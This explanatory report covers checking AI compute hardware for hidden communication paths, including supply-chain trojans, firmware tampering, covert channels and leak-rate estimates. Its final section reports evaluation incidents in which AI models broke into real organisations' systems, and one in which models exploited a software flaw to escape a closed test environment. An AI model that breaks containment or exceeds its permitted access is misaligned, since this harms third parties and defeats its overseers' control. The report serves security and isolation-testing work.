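# Verifying that AI compute hardware contains no hidden communication functionality

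## What is being checked, and what a check can show

Hardware verification for hidden communication means checking whether a computer can send or receive data in ways that its maker has not declared and its owner has not approved. A hidden communication function might be a small radio on a circuit board, a change to the circuits inside a chip, or altered startup software. This matters for artificial intelligence because a trained model is stored as a file. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are most of what a thief needs, and they sit in machines whose parts come from many companies in many countries. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists backdoors in servers, accelerators and networking gear among the threats to AI data centres, and describes the supply chain behind those parts as concentrated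 and poorly secured.

### An AI server and its rack

Modern AI data centres are built from racks, which are tall cabinets of flat servers called trays. A rack's main parts are accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The Vera Rubin NVL72, the current rack from the chip designer NVIDIA, holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. NVIDIA counts 1,296 chips in the rack, including its own chips and memory chips. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights of a running model and consists of memory chips stacked inside the same package as the processor.

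The general-purpose processors are the hosts, which run the operating system, fetch data and hand work to the accelerators. The two kinds of chip work closely together. For example, NVIDIA's Kyle Aubrey, in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, describes the host's memory and the GPU's memory as a single pool that a program can use.

NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide to an earlier rack, the DGX GB200, lists the rest. Each of its 18 compute trays has four network cards that link the accelerators to other racks, two more cards for storage and management traffic, and five solid-state drives. Nine other trays hold the switches that connect all 72 GPUs through copper connections at the back. In total, the compute trays alone have 144 high-speed network ports and 54 slower ones for management. Over longer distances, data travel as light through glass fibre, and optical transceivers convert electrical signals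 into light pulses and back again. Transceivers usually plug into a port, but in the newest Ethernet switch that Aubrey describes, the optics share a package with the switch chip.

Every tray also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. The BMC has its own network connection and works independently of the host's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can change start-up settings and install new firmware. It is a legitimate part, but it would give an intruder an excellent foothold.

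The rack also has power shelves, which convert the building's alternating current to about 50 volts of direct current. A metal bar distributes this current to the trays. Liquid flowing through cold plates cools the processors, and fans cool most other parts. Cables and pipes matter to a check because they cross the rack's boundary, and almost anything that does so can carry a signal. A path that carries data though it wasn't designed to, such as a power line, is called a covert channel.

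### Where a hidden function could sit

An added part is an extra component that someone fits to a board, a cable or a power supply, either at the factory or by interdiction, which means intercepting equipment in transit to alter it. Because the part is a physical object, an examiner may be able to find it by comparing the board with a golden reference, a specimen known to be clean.

Altered chip logic is much harder to see. Many chip companies own no factory, so they send a layout file (the chip's geometric plan, usually in GDSII format) to a foundry, which manufactures chips from other companies' designs. A digital chip contains millions of standard cells, which are small ready-made logic blocks. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change among these cells. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, explain that a trojan can enter with a design block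 bought from a third party or during outsourced manufacture, and that it can leak data, corrupt results or disable the chip.

An attacker can alter a device's firmware without changing its hardware. Firmware is software stored in a device that runs beneath the operating system, and network cards, GPUs, storage controllers and management controllers all have their own. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The usual defence is attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware it has loaded. That report is only as trustworthy as the device's root of trust, the component that all later checks on the device assume is correct.

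These alterations tend to happen at different stages. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), trojans are most plausibly inserted during design or manufacture, and firmware is most plausibly altered during programming, repair or refurbishment, when legitimate reprogramming can hide the change. No single company sees the whole supply chain, which for Vera Rubin includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries by NVIDIA's count. No method of examination can replace the others, because an X-ray of a board will not reveal altered firmware, and even a perfect firmware report does not show what the underlying circuits do.

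### What a hidden function needs

A function that sends data out is useful only if it has access to the data, a transmitter, a path out and a receiver.

The data a hidden device can access depends heavily on where the device is. A radio inside a fan housing is near the weights but has no connection to them. Lee and colleagues point out that stacked memory makes the data harder to reach, since an attacker cannot tap the wires between memory and processor when both share a package. A trojan inside the accelerator avoids this obstacle, and an attacker who controls the host's system software can reach any data the host handles without tampering with the accelerator.

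A hidden function could transmit data without an extra device if it controlled the system's existing network card. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, closes the network path, while shielding and electrical filters limit leakage through other paths. The US government's standards against leakage through electromagnetic and other emanations are called TEMPEST.

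Hidden communication also requires a receiver. A foreign intelligence service would have to place one within range of the building or have an insider carry it, while an adversary that owns the building can put one in the next room.

Removing any one of these makes the function useless, even if nobody ever finds it, so searching hardware and sealing rooms are partial substitutes. Data sent into the machine need a similar chain in the other direction, and a defence that measures only outgoing traffic will miss them.

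### Who wants the check

The most familiar user of such checks is an AI company protecting its weights from outsiders. It owns the hardware, chooses the suppliers and can open any machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for this case. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It aims to protect research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models as well as weights. Under the draft, how much of the US rulebook for secure facilities applies depends on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and AI systems acting on their own.

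A laboratory that isolates a model for an experiment may need only a few machines, which makes a thorough examination more affordable. But its standard is stricter because the sender it is guarding against may be the model itself, which could do harm by sending a single sentence, or learn something from one it received. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and the countermeasures largely overlap with those against states. They leave measures specific to misaligned models for later versions.

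The inspector of someone else's data centre is in the most awkward position, because the owner is a rival. In the other two cases, the inspector also owns and runs the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states might confirm that a data centre is used only for declared AI work. One of its proposals relies on network taps, devices that copy or record the traffic on a cable. A tap is of little use if data can go around it, so the inspector must rule out other routes on equipment that the other side bought, installed and controls.

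The owner also has secrets to keep from the inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the inspector receives only hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic, and the owner can confirm that nothing else is sent. To protect these secrets, the owner will also object to an inspector taking chips apart or reading firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be easy to confirm that a site is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher security that model weights require.

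*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes a "covert adversary", an owner who will exploit any gap but considers getting caught unacceptable. One successful inspection is enough to defeat such an owner. This gives the inspector an advantage over a company guarding a secret, which has to stop every attack.

### Why nobody can certify "no hidden function"

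No examiner can honestly say that a modern server contains no hidden communication function, which is the assurance all three would like.

One reason is size, since a single Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors by Aubrey's figures, and the 72 in a rack have about 24 trillion. Testing from the outside cannot cover everything they might do. Trying every value of just one 64-bit input, at a billion tests a second, would take about 585 years, and Lee and colleagues warn that a carefully designed trojan acts so rarely that normal factory tests miss it. Taking a chip apart gives better evidence but destroys the chip, so the chips in service cannot be the ones examined this way. Comparing a chip with a reference will not reveal a function that the designer put there, because the reference will have it too.

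The other reason is that clean hardware also leaks data. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary with the data it processes, and Lee and colleagues stress that this is inherent to the circuits and that designers cannot simply remove it. Proving that every part matches its design would therefore not prove that no data can escape. Cankaya and colleagues consider it "likely futile" to try to block even single bits outright.

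The claim therefore has to be narrow enough for evidence to support it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defences available in chip design and manufacture, finds none sufficient alone, and calls for trust in hardware to become "measurable rather than assumed". A measurable claim specifies the parts examined, the adversary assumed and the data rate tolerated. For example, examiners who have opened and X-rayed 18 trays might claim that an adversary able to alter boards in transit, but not chips at the foundry, cannot use those trays to send more than 5 kilobits per second out of the room. If they opened only a sample of the trays, the claim also needs a probability.

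Each element can fail separately. The X-rays don't show whether a trojan was inserted at the foundry, and the claim explicitly excludes that adversary. The design by Cankaya and colleagues covers only the cables that carry taps. It explicitly assumes that data has no other way out, which someone else must establish.

### How much can leave, and how fast

The tolerated rate is the easiest element to misjudge. It determines how long a leak takes, which is the size of the data in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, is 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, it would take 112 million seconds to leak, or about three and a half years. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* uses this example to argue that inspectors should tolerate a few kilobits per second, because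 defences are far cheaper when they don't have to prevent all leakage.

The table compares that rate with two others. The middle column is Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate of the rate at which an owner could hide data in the ordinary output of a 200,000-GPU cluster. The last column is the speed of the declared network cards in a recent NVIDIA rack, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*.

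| What leaves | Size | At 5 kilobits/s | At 40 megabits/s | At 800 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | 6 microseconds | under a nanosecond |
| Page of text, 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | 5 seconds | 0.6 milliseconds | 30 nanoseconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 560 billion bits | 3.5 years | 3.9 hours | 0.7 seconds |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion bits | 51 years | 2.3 days | 10 seconds |

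A limit on how fast data can leave the room could make stealing a model take years and still let an encryption key out in a twentieth of a second. Keeping the key in for just one year would require a limit of about one bit every 34 hours. A key can also be worth as much as the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies move large files between their most secure areas on encrypted physical media, and a thief who had already copied such a disk would need only the 32-byte key to read it. Keys therefore need separate protection, whatever the room's limit.

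Leak rates also add up across racks. If the 5 kilobits per second apply to each rack, and a hundred racks each send a different piece of the 70-billion-parameter model in parallel, the whole model will have leaked in 13 days. A claimed rate therefore means little unless the claim specifies whether it applies to a rack, a room or a site.

Limiting the rate at which data can leave still gives a company guarding its weights substantial protection, provided the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, a condition Thiergart and colleagues state expressly. It gives a laboratory with an isolated model very little protection, because even five kilobits per second allows 54 megabytes to leave each day, or some 18,000 pages of text. For an inspector, the limit is partly useful. A few kilobits per second are too little for the usual way of training one model across several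 sites, which requires constant exchange of large volumes of data. But an owner could run a forbidden computation entirely inside the building and smuggle out only its result. Cankaya and colleagues regard this as the main risk that remains once bulk transfer is impossible, and they propose checking separately how much computing the machines have done.

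## Who could insert hidden functions, and what the record shows

A chip company designs the AI accelerator, a foundry makes it, a packaging company joins it to its memory, and a contract manufacturer solders the result to a board. Carriers and customs officers handle the finished server, and technicians install and repair it. Any of these companies or people could in principle add a hidden communication function, but the difficulty varies greatly by stage, as does the evidence that anyone has done it.

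### Design and the foundry

Designers have the best access. A chip company's engineers, and the outside firms that sell it ready-made circuit blocks, know what each part of the chip is for, so they could put a hidden function where it reaches useful data and label it as something innocent. One engineer might manage this alone if colleagues reviewing the design missed it.

The best-known claim of a backdoor in a commercial chip concerns this stage. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, examined the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which customers configure after buying it. Military and industrial systems used it widely, and its maker promised that nobody could read a customer's configuration from the chip. The researchers found undocumented commands in the chip's test interface and extracted the secret key that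 protected them. They reported that an attacker with this key could read the configuration, reprogram the chip or destroy it. No update can remove the function, because it is part of the silicon. The researchers called it the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip.

Microsemi, the chip's maker, denied on 31 May 2012 that it had designed any feature for getting around customers' security, according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). It said it had an internal facility for factory testing, which it disabled in every chip it shipped. Skorobogatov and Woods replied that fully protecting the function required programming a special fuse, and that Microsemi didn't tell customers about it. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had gone through the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

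By then the dispute was largely about whether to call this a backdoor. Nobody showed that Microsemi meant it for spying, and Skorobogatov rejected press reports that a Chinese factory had planted it. An attacker also had to reach the chip's test port first, so the feature wasn't a means of communication. The case does illustrate how hard it is to assign blame. Skorobogatov and Woods point out that an outside examiner usually can't tell who inserted an undocumented feature, or at what stage. A dishonest designer can pass off a backdoor as a leftover test feature. Suspicions like the one Chinese regulators voiced about Nvidia's chips in 2025 are also hard for an honest designer to disprove.

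A foundry's engineers know less about the chip than its designers do. The layout file shows them every shape on the chip but doesn't explain what the circuits do. To insert a trojan, they would have to work that out, find room for extra cells or replace existing ones, and keep the chip passing its factory tests. They would also have to change the masks, the stencils for printing each layer, without alarming their colleagues. Every chip printed with a changed mask would carry the trojan, so it would also reach customers of no interest to the attacker, any of whom might find it. The attack is still attractive because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, a backdoor installed during manufacturing can bypass all other security mechanisms. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting a trojan.

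### Packaging and board assembly

Packaging companies could add a small piece of silicon beside where the weights are stored, inside a part that customers almost never open. But it would have to tap connections not designed for it, in a package with little spare room. There seems to be no public precedent for tampering at this stage either.

Tampering seems more plausible at the board factory, because an extra part could go unnoticed among the hundreds of small parts on a server board. The attacker would need people at the assembly plant and would probably also need to change the board's design files, because automatic inspection might otherwise flag the extra part.

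In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips, disguised as another kind of component, on motherboards made in China for Supermicro, a Californian server company (Meyer, 2018, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). *Everybody Does It*, The Intercept's review of supply-chain spying, recounts that Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources. Bloomberg said the chips were connected to the servers' BMCs and had affected more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon.

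Apple and Amazon denied Bloomberg's story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the companies' denials, and two of the story's named sources publicly questioned its conclusions. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) reported that the firm had tested a representative sample and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board that Bloomberg had pictured and boards that companies in the story had bought. Supermicro released neither the report nor the firm's name, but Fortune (2018) noted that Reuters had identified the firm as Nardello & Co. The audit is real evidence against widespread tampering but much weaker evidence against tampering aimed at a few customers, because a sample can easily miss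 a handful of altered boards and outsiders can't judge how thoroughly the firm examined them.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with an article that made broader claims, and Pixel Envy (2021) quotes its opening. Bloomberg reported that in 2010 the Pentagon found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China. It also reported that in 2014 Intel discovered Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site, and that in 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip in one manufacturer's machines. Only the 2015 warning concerned an added part. Bloomberg attributed the 2010 traffic to code hidden in the chips that start up the servers, which would make it a case of altered firmware.

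Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's new article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and quoted the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, as saying it could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred. The company acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question, which it could not verify, and that it had since retired the old update site. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, criticised the reliance on anonymous and second-hand sources and asked why no spy chip had turned up in public after more than two years. The security expert Bruce Schneier had made a similar objection in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), arguing that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph would have surfaced.

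Bloomberg's Supermicro story is unproven and probably wrong about mass tampering, but the kind of attack it described is technically plausible. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the story, told The Intercept that such an attack would have worked.

### Shipping

Interception in transit is the best documented route, because the evidence comes from the attacker's own files. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the NSA's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercept servers and routers on their way to a target, take them to a secret location, install "beacon implants", repackage the equipment and put it back into transit. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014. With it was a photograph of an NSA team working on equipment that Engadget's *Latest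 Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identified as a Cisco router.

The newsletter also describes a successful operation in which the NSA implanted beacons in equipment bound for Syria's state telephone company. Several months later, one of the beacons contacted the agency. The equipment turned out to carry the country's mobile network as well as its internet traffic, so the NSA could collect records of who called whom, and from where. In another case, which The Intercept found in a 2013 internal review, the NSA intercepted an order from a manufacturer in China for a network that was to carry classified phone calls.

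An operation like this requires advance knowledge of an order, access to the parcel, a workshop with skilled technicians, and enough speed to avoid a suspicious delay. But it doesn't require the manufacturer's cooperation, and only the chosen target receives the altered equipment. The newsletter ranks such operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit. Soviet agents also used this method when they bugged typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow during the Cold War.

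The precedent applies only partly to AI hardware. The newsletter does not specify whether the beacons were extra components or altered firmware. The Syrian beacon could also use the internet connection of the equipment it sat in, whereas in an air-gapped AI site it would have needed another channel. The NSA had at least considered that problem. A 2007 list of ideas for future projects, described by The Intercept, included attaching a short-range radio to a hard drive, but its inclusion does not show that the device was built.

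In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch buyers who were diverting restricted chips to China. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s version of the story, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, people in the supply chain said that the trackers were usually in the packaging, and that they didn't know who had put them there or where. Some were inside the servers themselves, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller, and that the authorities used them only on selected shipments under investigation. A location tracker doesn't need the server's data, so these were not spying implants, but they show that a state can get a radio into an AI server on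 its way to a customer.

### Installation and repair

Installers have authorized access to a machine once it reaches the data center, whereas someone intercepting a shipment has to gain access covertly. Installers can add a small part in minutes, and they know which rack the machine is going into. The Intercept (2014) reported that leaked NSA documents suggest clandestine agents may place implants in the field, but it described no specific case.

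Repair crews have an even better excuse for tampering, because their job is to replace parts and reload firmware. Remote updates give similar access to people who never enter the building. Bloomberg's account of the 2014 Intel breach describes this route, but the account is disputed.

The evidence that states have developed malicious firmware is stronger than the evidence that they have altered chips. According to The Intercept, a leaked 2012 page from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki appears to describe malicious start-up firmware from both China and Russia. In 2015, the security company Kaspersky reported finding malicious hard-drive firmware from an advanced hacking operation. Researchers have repeatedly attacked similar weaknesses in management controllers.

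### Posing as a supplier

An attacker can also become part of a supply chain instead of infiltrating it. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, most of them held by the armed group Hezbollah. The explosions and an attack on the group's walkie-talkies the next day killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400.

The Times of Israel's *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* (2024), a Reuters investigation, describes how the pagers reached their buyer. The model had never been on the market, so the people behind the operation invented a history for it. A licence let them sell it under the Gold Apollo name, an established Taiwanese brand. Web pages advertised it, two online shops listed its battery, and users on battery forums discussed the battery as if they knew it. A salesperson kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's purchasing manager agreed.

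Two retired Israeli agents later described the operation on American television. They said that shell companies, including one in Hungary, had tricked Gold Apollo into working with Israeli intelligence (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*). The wider operation had begun ten years earlier with the walkie-talkies.

Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious. At some point it also noticed that the batteries drained too quickly, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. Checking the supplier had failed because the attacker had forged the evidence a careful buyer would look for.

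According to a leaked wiki page cited by The Intercept, Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up several front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components. According to the same page, French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004, but the source for the French case had only indirect access to the facts.

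Nobody could pass off a fake Vera Rubin rack in this way, because it has one designer and large customers can easily check with that company. But cables, fans, power supplies and optical transceivers come from many firms, some of them little known, and reports of undeclared radios in Chinese-made power inverters and port cranes have raised the same worry about other industrial equipment. Most of these parts have no connection to the weights, but a transceiver handles all the traffic on its cable.

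### The assumed adversary and its cheaper options

The adversary in the SL5 draft could attempt any of these operations. Thiergart and colleagues assume that, besides the 1,000 experts, the years of work and the budget of up to $1 billion, it has skills years ahead of public research, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They reserve this description for such states' top-priority operations. Their main example of a target is an AI company close to automating its own research.

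The attacker's access may matter more than its money. Over four years, $1 billion is $250,000 a year for each of the 1,000 people, which would leave little for anything except staff. The attacker couldn't build an advanced foundry on that budget, but it might already have an agent working in an existing one.

Even so, a well-funded attacker has no reason to use a hardware implant when a cheaper method will work. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 70 gigabytes, so an employee could carry it out on a memory card. A stolen password may let an attacker reach the same file remotely, and the attacker can try again if it fails. A hardware implant takes months or years to prepare, is hard to correct after delivery, and may expose the whole operation if discovered.

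The record of attacks on AI systems fits this reasoning. The real supply-chain incidents described in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) involved software. In late 2022, for example, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit. The package collected sensitive files from the machines that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. For trojans in accelerators, the paper cites only research literature.

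Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that tampering during design or manufacture is highly risky for the attacker, who usually has better alternatives. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, said that most organisations have plenty of weaknesses that attackers can exploit without a supply-chain attack.

Most organisations are not air-gapped, however. A 2007 NSA presentation describes using supply-chain operations to reach isolated or complex networks, where ordinary hacking is harder. A 2009 joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies predicted that adversaries would turn to such resource-intensive methods to overcome the extra security on classified networks. Likewise, an AI company whose weights sit on internet-connected servers has little reason to worry about a hidden radio. If it disconnects those servers, vets its staff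 and allows only approved software, simpler attacks become much harder, and tampering with hardware becomes one of the few options left.

### Rarity or poor detection

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, traces public discussion of hardware trojans to the US Defense Department in 2005. The paper's own detection experiment had to use simulated changes. In more than twenty years, no malicious change by a foundry has been confirmed, which could mean that nobody has made one or that nobody has been able to find one.

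The strength of the evidence from a lack of reported trojans depends on how likely examiners would have been to find one if it existed. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that at least one commercial chip contains a malicious foundry change at 20%. If examiners would have had a 90% chance of finding and reporting such a change, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, it should lower the estimate to about 19%.

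The true figure for altered chips is probably closer to the low end, because hardly anyone takes a commercial chip apart to look for trojans. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, found that leading machine-learning detectors failed on test cases of realistic size. According to The Intercept, the US agencies acknowledged in their 2009 estimate that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably, and that victims were unwilling to report them. A 2012 passage attributed to the CIA warned that subtle changes made in design or manufacture could be impossible to detect by the practical means then available.

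The absence of reported tampering is stronger evidence where tampering is easier to see. Anyone with a good reference and a microscope can see an extra component on a motherboard, and the Supermicro story gave thousands of customers a reason to look. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against mass insertion, but only weak evidence that no one has altered a few boards for a single customer.

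The leaked NSA files avoid the detection problem because they record what an attacker did rather than what defenders found. According to The Intercept, they describe intercepted shipments, altered firmware and human agents, but no chip altered at a foundry. Simpler methods seem to have been enough for one of the world's best-equipped agencies. But the documents date from 2007 to 2013 and are only part of the NSA's records, and one programme worked with foreign companies to make products "exploitable" in ways that The Intercept doesn't specify.

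Malicious foundry changes are probably rare, mainly because they are difficult and attackers have had easier options. The absence of confirmed cases is only weak additional evidence of this, and it gives no assurance about a particular chip. The record also covers a period when few targets were as valuable as a leading AI model is now.

### Which routes are most plausible

For a company protecting weights on its own hardware, the routes rank roughly as follows, from most to least plausible:

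1. Insiders, stolen credentials and ordinary software flaws. They are cheap and common, and they require no tampering. Strict security makes them harder, but an insider remains a danger even behind an air gap.
2. Altered firmware. It leaves no extra part to find, and an attacker can install it in transit, during a repair or through an update. Network cards and BMCs already have the connections that a hidden function needs, and there is good evidence that states have developed malicious firmware for other devices.
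3. A part added in transit or during installation. The NSA's own records confirm that interception works, and it can be aimed at one buyer. In an air-gapped building, the part would still need access to the data and a way to send it out.
4. A component from a front company or an infiltrated small supplier. The pager operation shows how far a state will go to deceive a buyer, but most components that a little-known firm could sell to an AI company are far from the weights.
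5. A backdoor placed in a chip by its designers. It needs few people and can pass as a test feature. No proven case of spying exists, however, and discovery could ruin a company that sells to the whole industry.
6. Extra chips added to large numbers of boards at the factory. This is technically possible, but every additional copy increases the risk of discovery, and the best-known allegation remains unproven.
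7. A trojan added at the foundry. It demands the most skill and access and has no confirmed precedent. It stays on the list because it could defeat every other defence.

The order changes when an inspector is checking a rival's data centre. The owner's technicians can fit whatever they like before the inspector arrives, so the owner doesn't need to intercept parcels or use front companies. If the owner is a state that designs and manufactures its own accelerators, it can order the designers and the foundry to cooperate, which removes the main obstacles to the last route on the list.

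## Listing and testing the connections the hardware is known to have

The first practical step in a check is to list the connections that the makers have declared, because an intruder who finds one of these open doesn't need to plant anything. The compute trays in a DGX GB200 rack have 198 network ports in total, so the list for a hundred racks would include 19,800, plus any connections on the switches, power shelves and cooling equipment. Later searches also depend on the list, since an examiner who picks up a radio signal can call it undeclared only by knowing which signals to expect.

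### Drawing up the inventory

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, which are a reasonable starting point for listing its connections. The computing zone holds the accelerators and the fast links between them, and the storage zone holds training data and finished models. Outside traffic passes through the access zone, where a gateway takes in users' requests and data transfer nodes move large files in and out. Administrators configure and monitor all of this from the management zone.

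Their analysis does not cover the building, and they leave its power and cooling controls to a separate project. An inventory has to include the building's systems, because a contractor may monitor the chillers through a cellular modem and a fire alarm may have its own outside line.

It is worth compiling the list more than once, using different evidence each time. One person can work from manuals, purchase records and network switch settings, while another walks the room, traces every cable to both ends and notes the empty ports. A third version can come from recorded traffic, if the recording covers a restart and a maintenance visit, because some programs connect to their maker's servers only then. Any mismatch between the versions needs an explanation. An inspector in a rival's data centre has to rely mainly on the cables and the traffic, because the owner supplies the documents.

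| Connection | How to confirm it | How to close it | How to test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data networks | Trace cables; compare with switch settings | Unplug cables that leave the isolated area; remove unused transceivers | Try to reach outside addresses from each type of machine |
| Management ports | Find the port on every server, switch and power shelf | Put them on a network with no route out, or unplug them | Try to get out from the management network, and into it from the data network |
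| Vendor telemetry (reports sent to the maker) | List the installed monitoring programs; read the support contract | Uninstall them; block outgoing traffic by default | Record traffic through a restart and several days of work |
| Update services | List every program and device that fetches its own updates | Turn off automatic updates; carry in signed files by hand | Look for requests to update servers in the recorded traffic |
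| Location checks | Ask the maker; look for the program and the server it contacts | Uninstall the program, or arrange site visits instead | Run the accelerators offline for longer than the interval between checks |
| Wireless parts | Read manuals and radio-approval records; look inside | Remove the module or replace the equipment | Measure radio signals with the equipment running |

Some ways of closing a connection are easier to reverse than others. A firmware update, a factory reset or an administrator with the right password can undo a setting that disables a connection. Reconnecting an unplugged cable requires someone in the room, and replacing a removed radio module also requires a spare. Removing a part is usually the better choice if the machine still works without it.

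On many servers the BMC can share one of the host's network ports, and some BMCs switch to that port automatically when they detect no cable in their own. Unplugging the management cable may therefore move the BMC onto the data network instead of disconnecting it. The only way to be sure is to look for the BMC on both networks afterwards.

Telemetry is also easy to miss because it has two routes. A program on the host can read a GPU's temperature and power use and send them to the maker. On many servers, the BMC can read the same sensors without involving the host, so uninstalling the program closes only the first route.

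Closing update services leaves known flaws unpatched until someone carries the fix in by hand. The site needs a routine for manual updates, with a separate machine that downloads each update and checks the maker's signature.

Some servers contain declared radios, though these are more common in the equipment around servers. Dell has sold servers with an optional module called Quick Sync 2, which lets a technician manage the machine from a phone over Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Sensors on pipes, doors and power strips often have radios too. Equipment with a radio sold in the United States normally carries an identification number from the Federal Communications Commission, which can be used to look up a public file on the device. This makes declared radios fairly easy to list, but finding undeclared ones requires a physical search.

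### The test environments that were online by mistake

In 2026, models that several AI companies were testing reached real systems on the internet. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. All four happened during simulated hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online, and models broke into the systems of real organisations.

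Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the firm, Irregular, and attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Nobody had hidden any hardware, and the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic also criticized the models' behavior, but it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

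Relying on someone to notice a leak afterwards looks like a poor substitute for testing the isolation beforehand. One of the incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first review used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test runs, and the agent missed some of the runs that had internet access. A second review covered roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass selected 9.2 million for closer examination, and found no further case as serious. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations affected in the first incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

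A spokesperson for Irregular, quoted by EDRM (2026), said that an incident at Meta, another customer, arose from the same issue with the test environment. If a supplier makes a mistake in isolating a test environment, the mistake may affect every laboratory that uses it.

In OpenAI's incident that July, by contrast, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an environment that really was closed. A simple attempt to connect from inside would very likely have exposed the open path in Irregular's environments, but it would not have revealed OpenAI's flaw. Testing isolation therefore requires both checking that the barrier exists and attacking it.

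In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for outside testers require an environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection allowed is to the interface through which the tested model receives requests and returns answers. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for a way out of the environment, under close supervision, with the internet disconnected and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic has separately set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

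A laboratory that keeps both the model and its hardware in one room can be stricter, because it needs no exception for the model's interface. Otherwise the same lessons apply. Rereading the configuration can't show whether it blocks connections in practice, so someone has to try to reach the outside from every type of machine on the list, including the BMCs. The attempts should use both hostnames and IP addresses, over both IPv4 and IPv6, because a rule that blocks one may leave the other open. They should also go through any internal server that the isolated machines are allowed to use, such as a store of approved software, in case that server has its own connection to the outside.

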